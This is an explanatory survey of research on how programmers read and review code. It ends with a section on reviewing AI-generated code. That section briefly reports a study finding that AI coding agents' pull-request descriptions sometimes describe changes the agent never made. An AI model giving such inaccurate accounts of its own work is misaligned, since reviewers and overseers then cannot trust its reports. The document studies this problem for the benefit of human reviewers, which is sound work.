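Experience doesn't reliably protect programmers from being misled by their expectations. Hansen and colleagues showed people a program that picked out certain numbers from two lists, then printed the numbers that the original lists had in common. In 22% of answers, people gave the numbers shared by the shortened lists instead, and those with more Python experience were more likely to make this mistake. One participant explained that using the shortened lists had seemed the next logical step. Hansen and colleagues also expected experienced people to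 make more mistakes when a running total or product had the wrong starting value, but they found no sign of this. People have to use the starting value to work out an exact result, so this finding may not apply to readers who only skim.

Still, advising experts against reading this way would be a mistake. Siegmund and colleagues point out that no single programmer can fully understand most modern programs, so every reader has to decide what to skip. Expectation also seems to account for much of what makes experts good readers. O'Brien notes that when Soloway and Ehrlich gave experts programs that broke the usual conventions, the experts performed little better than novices.

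Whether the shortcut is safe depends on why someone is reading. A programmer looking for the place where the shop searches its orders needs to know only what each function is for, which beacons show quickly. Brooks's theory, as Tiemens describes it, is about understanding completed programs. If a program has been in use for years, people have probably found and fixed many of the places where the code's behavior didn't match its names. A reviewer can't assume this of a new change and must check whether the code does what its author intended. Beacons can still help the reviewer see quickly what a function should do and which lines its correctness depends on. In the binary search, one of those lines is the loop condition, and the reviewer has to work out what it does when `low` and `high` are equal.

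## How readers work upward from individual statements

A reviewer has to start from the code rather than from an expectation to work out what the binary search does when `low` and `high` are equal. In this approach, which researchers call bottom-up comprehension, the reader works out what individual statements do, then combines them into larger pieces until they understand the purpose of the whole program. Tracing is the most thorough way to begin.

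### Tracing the faulty search

Suppose the shop has three orders, numbered 1, 3 and 5, and someone looks for order 5. It is at position 2, so `binary_search([1, 3, 5], 5)` should return 2.

| Loop test | `low` | `high` | `mid` | Number at `mid` | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < 2 is true | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 is too small, so `low` becomes 2 |
| 2 < 2 is false | 2 | 2 | – | – | The loop ends and the function returns −1 |

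The function reports that order 5 doesn't exist, although it never checked position 2. To finish the second row of the table, a reader has to work out whether 2 is less than 2, which a reader who recognises a binary search has no particular reason to ask.

The trace exposes the fault only because of the input chosen. A search for order 3 succeeds in the first round, and a search for order 2, which doesn't exist, correctly gives −1. The quickest input to try is a list with a single number. Both limits then start at 0, the loop never runs, and the function can't find that number. The reader also has to know what the right answer would be. A trace of the shop's delivery charge gives 40.50 euros, but it doesn't show whether the customer should have paid 41.

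Tracing soon takes a lot of memory and time. Even in this example, the reader has to remember the list, the wanted number, three variables and their place in the code, which is close to Miller's limit of about seven items. Writing the values down relieves memory but takes time. A loop that adds up a thousand prices repeats a thousand times, and ten independent conditions in a row allow 1,024 routes through a program, while each trace covers only one. *Comprehension of 'Large' Programs in the Context of a Program Maintenance Task* (1987), a study of computer scientists adding features to a telephone system of about 9,000 lines, describes careful line-by-line reading as appropriate for 20 lines and obviously impossible for a million.

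### Storing the meaning and dropping the wording

In *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, Shneiderman and Mayer (1979) proposed that readers use two kinds of knowledge to turn statements into chunks. Syntactic knowledge covers the details of one language, such as what `//` means in Python. People learn it by rote and forget it easily. Semantic knowledge is more general and ranges from what variable assignment means to how a binary search works.

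In this account, a reader uses syntactic knowledge to decode a few statements and semantic knowledge to see what they do together. The reader builds a mental model with several levels, and can understand one level without understanding the others. For example, someone may know that a function searches a list without understanding its loop condition, or understand every line without realising that the function performs a search.

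Shneiderman and Mayer's evidence includes the mistakes people made in the 1976 recall experiment. Experienced programmers sometimes reordered statements whose order didn't matter, or changed a variable's name throughout. Their versions still did the same job as the original, so they had probably remembered the program's meaning and rebuilt the wording.

In another of their experiments, 60 students at the end of a first programming course modified a 26-line program and later tried to recall it. Half had a version with a five-line comment (a note for human readers, which the computer ignores) at the top, describing what the whole program does. The other half had many small comments, each describing a line or two. The students with the single high-level comment did significantly better at both tasks. Shneiderman and Mayer concluded that a high-level comment helps readers organise statements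 into chunks, while low-level comments only repeat what the code already shows. But Brooks's top-down reader would also want a description of the whole program first, so this result doesn't favour either theory.

### Pennington's experiments with professional programmers

Nancy Pennington asked what the first chunks consist of. If experts organise their memory of a program by plans, they should link `total = 0` closely to `total = total + price`, because both belong to the plan for a running total. If they organise it by control flow, the order in which the computer carries out statements, the link should be weaker, because the first line comes before the loop and the second is inside it.

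Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, tested 80 professional programmers with about ten years' professional experience on average. Half worked mainly in FORTRAN and half in COBOL, a language for business programs. Each studied eight 15-line pieces of code for four and a half minutes apiece, then saw single lines and said whether each had been in the code. People tend to recognise an item faster just after seeing another item that they store with it in memory. The programmers were 105 milliseconds faster after a line from the same block of control flow than after a line from the same plan. This difference was small, since a correct answer took about 2.7 seconds, but it rose to 237 milliseconds among the quarter of programmers who understood the code best.

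The programmers also answered yes-or-no questions about the code. The table gives their error rates, with similar questions about the shop's original `order_total` function.

| Subject of the question | Wrong answers | Similar question about `order_total` |
|---|---|---|
| A single operation | 15% | Does `total` start at zero? |
| Control flow | 21% | Does the function add the last price before it takes off the discount? |
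| Data flow (how values affect one another) | 28% | Does `discount` affect the value of `total`? |
| The program's state at some moment | 30% | When the loop ends, does `price` hold the last price? |
| What the code achieves | 34% | Does the function work out what a customer owes? |

Guessing would give 50% wrong answers, so a 34% error rate is poor for experienced professionals. Pennington concluded that readers first divide a program into sequences, loops and conditions, and work out its purpose later. This goes against the idea that experts recognise plans in code as quickly as chess players recognise positions. The finding doesn't show that experts lack plans, and Pennington allowed that they may use them later in the process of understanding a program.

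The order in the table also depends partly on the language. FORTRAN programmers did better on questions about a program's purpose than on questions about data flow, while COBOL programmers did especially badly on questions about its purpose. The pieces of code also came from larger programs, with no documentation and little else to suggest their purpose, whereas Brooks's readers normally have at least a title to start from.

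Pennington's second experiment was more realistic. Forty of the same people, chosen from the best and worst quarters, studied a 200-line program in use at a Chicago firm. An introductory comment explained that the program kept track of the space for cables in a building. After 45 minutes, the participants still did best on control flow, with data flow close behind. In their written summaries, 57% of the statements described procedure and only 13% described what the program was for.

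The programmers then spent up to 30 minutes modifying the program. When they answered questions again, they did best on those about data flow and purpose, and worse on those about control flow. Pennington suggested that they had built two representations. One, which von Mayrhauser and Vans call the program model, describes the code as a procedure. The other, the situation model, describes the things in the world that the code is about. For example, `total = total + 5` adds five to a number in the program model and charges a customer for delivery in the situation model.

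Pennington attributed the shift to the task and not just to the extra time, because it was stronger in people who had thought aloud as they worked, but she called this explanation speculative. The participants also did not know for the first 45 minutes what change they would have to make, and a programmer with a definite task might think about purpose sooner.

### What the best readers did differently

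Twenty of the programmers had thought aloud while studying the cable program. Pennington's final report on the project, *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1986), used these recordings to compare the best readers with the worst. Some of the weak readers followed the code in great detail but rarely asked why the program needed a particular step. They understood the details but made mistakes about what those details accomplished together. Others jumped from a variable name or a single operation to a conclusion about cables and buildings. They made many mistakes about the program's purpose, and a few invented fanciful stories about it.

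The best readers related the code to the building's cables. After working out a procedure, they restated it in terms of cables, and if the result made no sense, they went back to find their mistake. They also used what they knew about cables to predict what the code should contain, then checked.

The same check would help with the binary search. A reader who traces the code as far as −1 has learned something about the program model. In the shop's terms, −1 means that a customer who placed order 5 will hear that the order doesn't exist. Even someone who has never studied search methods can see that this is wrong.

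Pennington points out that experience alone can't explain the difference, because all the programmers were experienced. But the analysis was still in progress when she reported it, and it doesn't show that moving between levels causes better understanding. People who already understand a program may find it easier to talk about both the code and the building.

### The questions readers ask

For *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987), Stanley Letovsky recorded professional programmers thinking aloud to study how they get from reading a statement to understanding it. He identified recurring events, including questions about the code and conjectures that might answer them. Von Mayrhauser and Vans list three kinds of conjecture from his work: guesses about why a piece of code exists, how the program achieves some goal, and what a thing is, such as whether a name refers to a variable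 or a function. These guesses range from very uncertain to almost certain.

In the binary search, a reader might ask why the code sets `low` to `mid + 1` instead of `mid`. It does so because the function has already checked the middle number. Asking how the search deals with the last remaining number would lead directly to the bug. In Letovsky's theory, a reader can also carry on reading without connecting a goal to any code. This is sensible in a long program, provided the reader remembers that the question is still open.

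An earlier experiment shows how a reader can consider a question answered too soon. Letovsky and Soloway videotaped six professionals changing a 300-line personnel records program so that it could restore a deleted record. Only three finished in the 90 minutes allowed. The existing code for deleting a record ended by setting the record's position to zero, because another part of the program would otherwise have reused that position as a shortcut in the next search.

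Four of the six visibly reacted to this line. One was very confused and followed the value forward through the program until he found what it did. A more experienced programmer saw in the documentation that zero meant "no such record" and immediately took this as the explanation. His answer was plausible but wrong, and his version of the program therefore ran unnecessary searches. Another participant had to decide whether the new feature should add to a count of changes. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," he said, and copied the line. The program used the count only to decide whether it needed to save the file, so restoring a record should have lowered it.

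Letovsky and Soloway warn that recordings take so long to analyse that studies like this almost always involve few people, who may be unusual. Thinking aloud may also change how people read, as it apparently did in Pennington's second experiment. These studies are good evidence that experienced programmers make such mistakes, but they can't show how often.

### Reading the whole program or only part of it

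Readers also have to decide how much of a program to read. In *Mental models and software maintenance*, David Littman and colleagues (1987) videotaped experienced programmers extending a personnel database. Some read systematically, following data through the program to learn how its parts affected one another. Others read as needed, studying only the parts they thought they would have to change. The systematic readers all made successful changes, while the others all failed because they missed interactions between parts of the program.

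This result is strikingly clean, but the programmers chose their own strategies, so the systematic readers may have been better programmers to begin with. The program was also only about 200 lines long. In *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, Koenemann and Robertson (1991) asked 12 experienced programmers to make one of four changes to a 636-line program. Nobody read systematically. On average, the programmers looked at less than a third of the code, and nobody looked at much more than half. They generally did well but missed some interactions, most of which Koenemann and Robertson thought would have shown up as soon as anyone tested the program. Koenemann and Robertson found only two cases of a programmer intensively working through how a piece of code executed.

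They concluded that systematic reading takes too much effort as programs grow. A later experiment with a much larger program, reported by Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, casts some doubt on this. It gave 38 computer science students six hours to make two changes to a 3,600-line library system. The researchers expected the systematic readers to do worse, but those students were more likely to produce correct solutions. However, the students again chose how to read, and six hours is generous for two changes. Systematic reading probably does help people find distant interactions, but nobody can read all of a very large program this way. A practical compromise is to follow the values that a change affects wherever they go and leave the rest of the program unread.

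### Switching between levels

Most of these readers worked in more than one direction, and von Mayrhauser and Vans tried to account for this in an integrated model. Its three processes are top-down reading, building Pennington's program model, and building her situation model, and all three use a shared store of knowledge. Any of them can take over at any time and use what the others have produced.

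Suppose a reader working through unfamiliar code line by line notices a swap inside a loop. The swap is a beacon that suggests a sort, so the reader switches to top-down reading and looks for the rest of the sort. Familiar code prompts the same switch. The reader goes back to working out individual statements when they reach a section they don't recognise or their guess turns out to be wrong.

A model in which readers can switch direction at any time fits the evidence, including the changes of direction that Koenemann and Robertson observed, better than either direction alone. But it also fits almost any recording after the event, because it doesn't specify how strong a beacon must be to cause a switch, or how long a reader will struggle with a line before trying something else. Von Mayrhauser and Vans acknowledged in 1995 that theories in this field were still being developed. Most of the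 experiments they surveyed were observational, and only one used a program of more than 40,000 lines.

The model supports a few rough predictions. People should read more from the bottom up when familiar names are removed or when the program is about an unfamiliar subject, though the second prediction held for only some of the professionals in Shaft and Vessey's study. A less obvious prediction is that readers won't switch to tracing code that looks familiar but is wrong, such as the faulty binary search, because none of their guesses about it fail. A stronger test would be to predict where particular readers will switch and which faults they will miss as a result.

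### The skills a reader needs

A reader of unfamiliar code needs to know exactly what its statements do. Someone who thinks that `<` includes equal numbers will fill in the second row of the trace wrongly and conclude that the search works. The reader also has to follow values into other parts of the program and distinguish plausible guesses from what they have checked. The experienced programmer who explained away the zero probably knew enough to trace it but didn't see that he needed to.

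With deceptive code, nothing prompts the reader to slow down, so they need a habit that doesn't depend on suspicion. One reasonable habit is to trace every important loop with the smallest input that could go wrong, then state what the result would mean for the program's users. For the binary search, that input is a list with one order, which takes a few seconds to trace.

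## How reviewers understand a proposed change

Most experiments on top-down and bottom-up reading gave people a single version of a program. A reviewer usually sees a diff instead, which is a display of the differences between the old version and the new one. For the shop's delivery charge, it would look something like this, with a plus sign in front of each new line:

```
      for price in prices:
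          total = total + price
+     if total < 50:
+         total = total + 5
      return total * (1 - discount)
```

The diff makes the new lines easy to find but leaves out most of the program. It doesn't show that the refunds page also uses `order_total`, or why the shop wants the change. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), a paper on the order in which people review code, cites research which found that engineers most needed to know the reason for a change, and relied mainly on the change author's description to find it.

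Reviewers also have to reach a verdict, often quickly. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) reports on 34 real reviews by ten developers at a multinational software company. A researcher sat beside the developers and asked them to think aloud. The reviews took 19 minutes on average and ranged from one minute to 75. The researchers sorted the developers' remarks by the question behind them, and found 297 about how the code worked and 315 about whether it was good enough. In about three-quarters of the reviews, the reviewer voted for the change, often with comments they trusted the change's author to deal with.

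### Why reviews find fewer faults than people expect

The finding that understanding is the hardest part of review comes from Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They observed and interviewed 17 people reviewing code at Microsoft, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. In the interviews, understanding came up more clearly than any other difficulty. Some people mentioned a lack of time, but understanding the change was what took the time.

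Among the programmers surveyed, 44% said their main reason for reviewing was to find defects. But only 14% of review comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small logical errors, such as a wrong condition. Twice as many comments suggested improvements, for example to make the code more readable. The programmers also said that finding defects requires more understanding than any other goal of review. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that reviewers often don't understand a change well enough to find its deeper defects.

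The 14% comes from discussions with at least two comments. It leaves out any defect that an author fixed without replying, so it does not measure how many defects reviewers find. But the figure is consistent with the interviews, in which some people admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs in unfamiliar code.

### How ten experienced reviewers worked

In *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues studied how good reviewers come to understand a change. They observed ten people. They recruited six through two companies, where other developers had recommended them as great reviewers, and approached the other four individually. The eight who gave details of their background had been programming for 3 to 37 years, and all still programmed at least weekly.

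Each participant reviewed changes from their own queue while thinking aloud on a video call, then answered questions about their reviews. The 25 changes ranged from two lines to more than 34,000, although the largest was mostly an automatically generated file. Because these were real changes, the researchers had no list of faults to score the reviewers against, so the study describes how respected reviewers work but does not measure how much they miss.

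The researchers analysed the recordings using Letovsky's theory, in which a full understanding has three parts: what the code should achieve, what it does, and which pieces of code serve which goals. For the delivery charge, a reviewer needs to know the shop's rule, work out what the two new lines do, and check that together they carry out the whole rule.

In 23 of the 25 reviews, the reviewer began by gathering context. In the other two, the reviewer already knew the background. Reviewers used the title and description of the change in 21 reviews, the team's issue tracker in 11, and earlier discussion of the change in 10. In a fifth of the reviews, they also had to look at other changes.

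The developers in Gullstrand Heander's study also started with context, including who had written the change. One expected the change to include tests because its author had looked after a testing system for years. Getting an overview first may also help reviewers find defects. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* summarises two eye-tracking experiments in which people who spent longer on a first scan of the whole code found defects faster.

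Reviewers mostly read changes of up to 176 lines from top to bottom, but did so less often with larger ones. Some dealt with easy parts first, such as renamed variables, so that they could concentrate on the rest. Others started at the core of the change and followed the data from there to the code that used it. Many divided a large change into parts, for instance by reading the author's commits one at a time or separating the tests from the code they tested. Splitting a change up makes it easy to lose the overview, so in two reviews the reviewer finished by reading the whole change from start to end.

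Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli point out in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* that review tools list changed files alphabetically and leave reviewers to work out how the pieces fit together. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers were worse at finding defects in the files that the tool showed last.

The reviewers did not always try to understand the whole change. Some checked only the parts they knew most about, and some stopped partway through. One said he trusted the automated tests for very large changes. Another said they had reviewed only part of a change because "it is impossible to fit [it] into my head". Reviewers could also leave questions for a later round, ask the author, or rely on a colleague who knew the area better. Participants in a comprehension experiment can rarely do any of this, so their results may not show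 how well a team understands a change.

### Comparing a change with an expected and an ideal solution

To judge a change, the reviewers often compared it with another version they had in mind. One kind, which Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues call an expected solution, is what the reviewer thinks the author has probably done. One reviewer saw from a change's title that it would count "lazy loads", cases where a program fetches data only when it needs it. The reviewer guessed that the author would count them for each request and record the result, and the code did so. Reviewers also based expectations on earlier rounds of review and on agreements with the author before the work began.

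An ideal solution is the best version the reviewer can think of, whether or not the author was likely to write it. Reviewers used it to suggest improvements but didn't insist on it. One reviewer was willing to accept a solution he didn't consider better, as long as it solved the problem and wouldn't cause trouble later.

Suppose a reviewer at the shop reads that orders under 50 euros should carry a 5-euro delivery charge. They will expect a comparison with 50 and an addition of 5. The proposed change has both, so it meets the expectation. A reviewer who thinks about how they would do it themselves might come up with a separate function:

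```
def delivery_charge(goods_total):
    if goods_total < 50:
        return 5
    return 0
```

The checkout page would add this charge to the discounted price of the goods, and `order_total` would stay as it was. Unlike this version, the proposed change discounts the delivery charge and alters a function that other pages may use. The reviewer now has two good questions for the author, even though nothing in the code looked wrong.

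This helps reviewers notice faults in code that looks familiar, but only if the version they imagine is detailed enough to conflict with the fault. A reviewer who expects only two limits and a midpoint in a binary search will find them in the shop's faulty version too. One reviewer approved a change because it was "pretty much what I expected to see". Approving changes this way is efficient, but riskier when the expectation is vague.

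It is unclear how often reviewers make such comparisons, and Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers don't always form an alternative version. The researchers took the distinction between expectations and ideals from a psychological theory about how people judge themselves, so they were looking for both from the start of their analysis. The reviewers' words support the distinction, but another team might have categorized the same recordings differently.

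Gullstrand Heander and colleagues interpret similar behaviour differently. They compare review with a model of decision-making that the psychologist Gary Klein developed from studies of fire and military commanders. In Klein's model, experienced people recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones, imagine how an obvious action would turn out, and take the first action that seems likely to work. A reviewer who works this way asks whether a change is good enough and may never consider what the best version would be. The two accounts are compatible if reviewers imagine an alternative mainly when something about a change bothers them, though neither study tested this.

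### Whether imagining a better solution is a design skill

A reviewer who compares a change with an ideal solution has to think of that solution first, which is much the same work as designing the code. Programmers normally learn to design by writing programs, which makes them choose between possible versions and deal with the consequences. This suggests that people who have written little code will be worse at this part of review, but neither of the two observational studies tested that inference. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues say that ideal solutions draw on programming experience, personal preference and knowledge of good practice. Their participants had all three, so the study can't show which of them is necessary.

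One argument for the inference is that finished code shows readers the solution its author chose but not the alternatives that failed. However, reviews often show rejected versions and a colleague's reasons for rejecting them, so a person might learn to compare designs by following many reviews. Davies's comparison of programmers with and without design experience also suggests that design skill is partly separate from time spent programming.

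If writing code does teach people to judge it, those who have written more should generally find more faults.

### Whether experience predicts finding faults

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) provides some of the most detailed evidence. Fifty developers, nearly all professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor they had never worked on. The changes contained 22 faults, most of which the researchers had added.

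Six of the faults were delocalized, meaning a reader has to combine information from several places to find them easily. In one, the code passed two values to a function in the wrong order. The line looks fine until the reader compares it with the function's definition.

The main question was whether working memory, which holds information while a person is using it, helps reviewers find faults. The researchers measured it in 45 of the participants by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. They also asked all participants about their experience and habits. The table shows how strongly each factor was associated with the number of faults found, where 0 means no association and 1 means that the factor and the number of faults rank participants in the same order.

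| Factor | All faults | Delocalized faults |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the reviews | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Professional development experience | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| How often the person reviews code | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| How often the person programs | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Experience with Java, the language used | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Working memory | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Working memory was associated with finding delocalized faults but not with finding the others. People with more years in the profession found somewhat more faults, as did people who reviewed often. But when Baum and colleagues looked for the combination of factors that best predicted the results, it did not include years of experience. For all faults together, the only predictor was time spent. For delocalized faults, the predictors were time spent, working memory, review practice, and whether the person took part at a company's office or online.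 With so few people, a different sample could easily have produced a different combination.

How often participants programmed made almost no difference in the experiment, but 47 of the 50 programmed at least once a week. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that reviewers need to keep writing code, and it can't show what happens to reviewers who stop or who never wrote much.

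The size of the change had a clearer effect. Reviewers found the swapped values 76% of the time in the small change, but found faults of the same type only 32 to 40% of the time in one of the large changes. Even a good reviewer will probably miss more in a large change, although the experiment doesn't show whether reviewers were overloaded or just made less effort.

The case for relying on years of experience is even weaker in security review. When researchers hired 30 developers to check a small web application with seven known security flaws, none found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so they may have differed partly in how readily they reported a flaw.

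These results concern years of experience and habits, which are only rough proxies for skill. Ten years in the profession may include a lot of design work or very little, and may include no security work at all. Researchers could test the inference about design by asking reviewers to sketch their own solution before seeing a change, then checking whether those with better sketches found more faults. If they did, the next question would be whether people can learn to make good sketches without writing much code.

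### Familiarity with the code

Reviewers think that knowing the files matters a great deal. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to find subtle defects.

Records from Microsoft suggest that reviewers can become familiar with code quickly. Developers found only about a third of review comments on their code useful when the reviewer had not seen that part of the code before. According to the blog Entropic Thoughts, the share rose to about 67% by the third review of the same code and reached the project's long-term average by the fourth. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015), which covers 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects, reports that the proportion of useful comments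 rose sharply during a reviewer's first year.

Turzo and Bosu found no significant association between the usefulness of reviews and whether the reviewer had written or reviewed the same files before, but reviewers with more coding experience gave more useful reviews. This somewhat supports the view that writing code helps, though people with more coding experience have usually read more code as well.

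The conflict with the Microsoft figures may come partly from what counts as useful. A comment can help an author without identifying a fault. For example, someone in their first week at the shop could suggest a clearer name for `total` but not realize that the change will alter refunds.

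## What changes for the reader when AI wrote the code

Reviewers often draw on what they know about a change's author, such as the author's experience with testing. They lose these clues when a coding agent writes the change. The code is usually tidy whether or not anyone thought the problem through, there may be nobody who knows why it was written that way, and there tends to be more of it. Researchers have measured some of these differences, but others are supported mostly by argument.

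### What names and comments reveal about the author

When a person writes a function called `binary_search`, with variables `low`, `high` and `mid`, the names are some evidence that the author knows how a binary search works. Language models generate code by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, so they easily produce conventional names, even in code that is wrong. In the May 2026 essay *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that this makes faults harder to detect. A reviewer can often catch a person's slip or misunderstanding by thinking differently from the author, but AI-generated code looks plausible even when it is faulty.

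Spinellis also argues that AI has removed a check on understanding. Programmers who don't understand a program usually can't get a substantial change to work. With AI help, they can accept a change that passes every automated test and wrongly believe they understand it. The evidence for these arguments comes from general psychology rather than measurements of code review. It includes research on how people overestimate their ability to explain devices such as sewing machines.

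The code itself is easier to measure. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, compared Python functions that people wrote before 2022 with functions that five recent AI models wrote for the same 2,735 tasks. They scored readability automatically, and the two kinds of code came out about equal. The AI version scored higher in 57% of comparisons on tasks from real projects and in 51% on programming puzzles. They then classified the problems in less readable samples of each kind:

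| Problem | Human-written samples | AI-written samples |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate comments | 60 | 10 |
| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 |
| Needless complexity | 41 | 48 |
| Poor names | 22 | 21 |
| Comments that only repeat the code | 3 | 24 |

The scoring method agreed with human experts on only about three-quarters of the test samples, and nobody's understanding was measured. Still, the comments are a plausible problem for reviewers. People tend to explain the odd parts of their code and leave the simple parts uncommented, so a comment can signal that something needs care, but not when every step has one. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who built a program with a coding agent understood it better when its main file had fewer lines and a smaller proportion of comments. That is only a correlation, and people who already didn't understand their program may have ended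 up with longer files.

### Missing reasons

Suppose an agent wrote the code for the shop's delivery charge. The person who requested it knew that small orders should cost 5 euros more, but may never have considered whether the discount should cover delivery. The agent made the discount cover delivery by putting the new lines above it. A colleague who asks a year later why the discount works this way may find that nobody had a reason.

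*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in larger changes, where a developer can see that an agent rearranged the links between parts of a program but not why. Human authors also forget their reasons or leave the company, and questions about rationale were already the largest group in LaToza's list of hard questions. But a human author usually had a reason at the time and could explain it during the review.

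The prompt, the instruction someone gave the AI, can fill part of the gap. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners review code in which some passages were labelled as AI-written and came with a prompt. Fourteen reviewers used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. But a prompt records only what someone asked for, and the shop's prompt would not have mentioned the discount.

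Agents also write descriptions of their changes, and these seem to be mostly accurate. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests (changes submitted for review) from five agents and found that 1.7% had descriptions that clearly didn't match the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. When they classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand, the most common type was a description of changes the agent never made. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports that agents' descriptions generally fit their changes.

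The true rate may be somewhat higher than 1.7%, because the automatic score missed nearly half the mismatches in a hand-checked sample. The score compared features such as the length of the description with the size of the change, and the file types mentioned with those altered, so a description could pass and still give a wrong reason for the change, or none.

### Comprehension debt

The growth in code is better documented, for instance in Chen and Stratton's firms. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and similar tools, most of whom also use them. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "People have started to give up" on reading them. Interviewees also complained that agents wrote very long functions, added new conditions to old code instead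 of reorganising it, and left old versions in place beside the new ones, so that readers had to understand both.

Practitioners call the result comprehension debt, which Osmani (2026) defines in *Comprehension Debt* as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone genuinely understands. Lyu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases in which a team knowingly puts off understanding code because it works. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one interviewee said, adding that there was no choice but to keep moving. The lack of understanding becomes a problem when someone has to change the code. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes a student who had working generated code but struggled to understand even its simplest syntax when it needed changing.

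These accounts show that people recognise the problem, but they don't measure it. Fifteen of Lyu's 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, which may produce unusual amounts of code. Even before AI, no one fully understood most large programs. But parts of a program can now go into use without anyone ever having understood them, which may be new, because human authors usually understood their own code at least when they wrote it. Storey (2026) suggests that teams require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before release. Practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) recommend regular reviews of how well the team understands AI-heavy changes. Both remedies take up time that the teams were trying to save by using AI.

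### Simple syntax and difficult judgements

AI agents mostly write Python with basic constructs. In *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026), Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues analysed 3,441 of the 5,027 Python files in 591 pull requests by three agents. They used a tool that sorts Python constructs, such as lists and `if` statements, into six proficiency levels modelled on those used for foreign languages. Over 90% of the constructs belonged to the two basic levels and less than half a percent to the highest.

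Human code was similar to agent code. In 39 projects to which both people and agents contributed, basic constructs made up more than 88% of each group's code. The analysis covered only accepted changes and left out two major agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, because their work appears under a person's name. Temkulkiat and colleagues suggest that maintaining agents' code may be no different from maintaining people's.

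That seems right for the vocabulary of the code, but counting constructs shows only who can read the code, not whether it does what it should. The shop's delivery charge needs only an `if` statement, which is at the lowest level, and an addition. A reviewer can understand both completely and still not know whether the discount should cover delivery. Twenty simple functions can also divide up a job badly, and a reader will see this only by considering how they fit together.

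What counts as basic also depends on the reader. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five tasks each to 32 students who had taken one introductory course, for a total of 160 tasks. In each task, students read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs, then read AI-generated code for the function and predicted what the code would actually return. They got all three predictions right in 59.3% of tasks when working from the description, but in only 32.5% when working from the code. In 55 of the 95 tasks where they got all three right from the description, they got at least one wrong from the code.

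More than half the students reported seeing Python features they didn't know, such as a short notation for reversing a word. The students also did significantly worse on faulty code, which made up half the tasks. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same answer for the code as for the description at least once when the code did something else. They had apparently worked out what the function was meant to do and assumed the code did it, although the researchers had warned them about bugs.

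The study suggests that one course is not enough to prepare people to check code. It doesn't show that AI-written code is harder to read than human-written code, because the students saw no human-written code for comparison. Hansen's participants made a similar mistake when function names didn't match what the functions did. The AI model, Code Llama, was also much weaker than current ones.

Experienced programmers vary widely in how closely they read generated code. In February 2025, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used "vibe coding" to name his practice of accepting whatever the AI wrote without reading the diffs. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, June 2025) analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which self-described vibe coders thought aloud as they worked. They mostly scanned the code rapidly, then tried out the application, and sometimes edited the code by hand. Sarkar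 and Drosos concluded that vibe coding still takes programming expertise, partly to evaluate code quickly and partly to know when to stop relying on the AI.

Zi's students mostly traced code and often lacked the knowledge to do it correctly. The experienced programmers in the videos could recognise what they saw and run it, which is far quicker than tracing. But someone scanning the shop's binary search would find every beacon in place, and a few test searches would reveal the fault only if one happened to be for an order that the code misses. The sample was only five videos, and the study had no list of known faults to show what the programmers overlooked.

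### Whether AI-written faults are harder to find

If Spinellis is right, reviewers should miss more faults in AI-written code than comparable faults in human-written code. Most direct comparisons measure something else. Several count the problems that automatic analysis tools find:

- Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found AI-generated code simpler and more repetitive, but with more high-risk security vulnerabilities. Human code had more problems that make it hard to maintain.
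- *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) reports fewer bugs overall in AI-written Python, but occasional structural problems in the hardest tasks that the human solutions did not have.
- *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports that people and AI models tend to make different kinds of errors. Human-written Python produced more warnings than the code of two models and fewer than that of a third.

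These tools mostly check for known patterns, and many of their warnings concern style or structure rather than wrong results. They would probably not flag the binary search's `low < high`. The counts are therefore weak evidence about the faults left for a human reader, or how visible those faults are.

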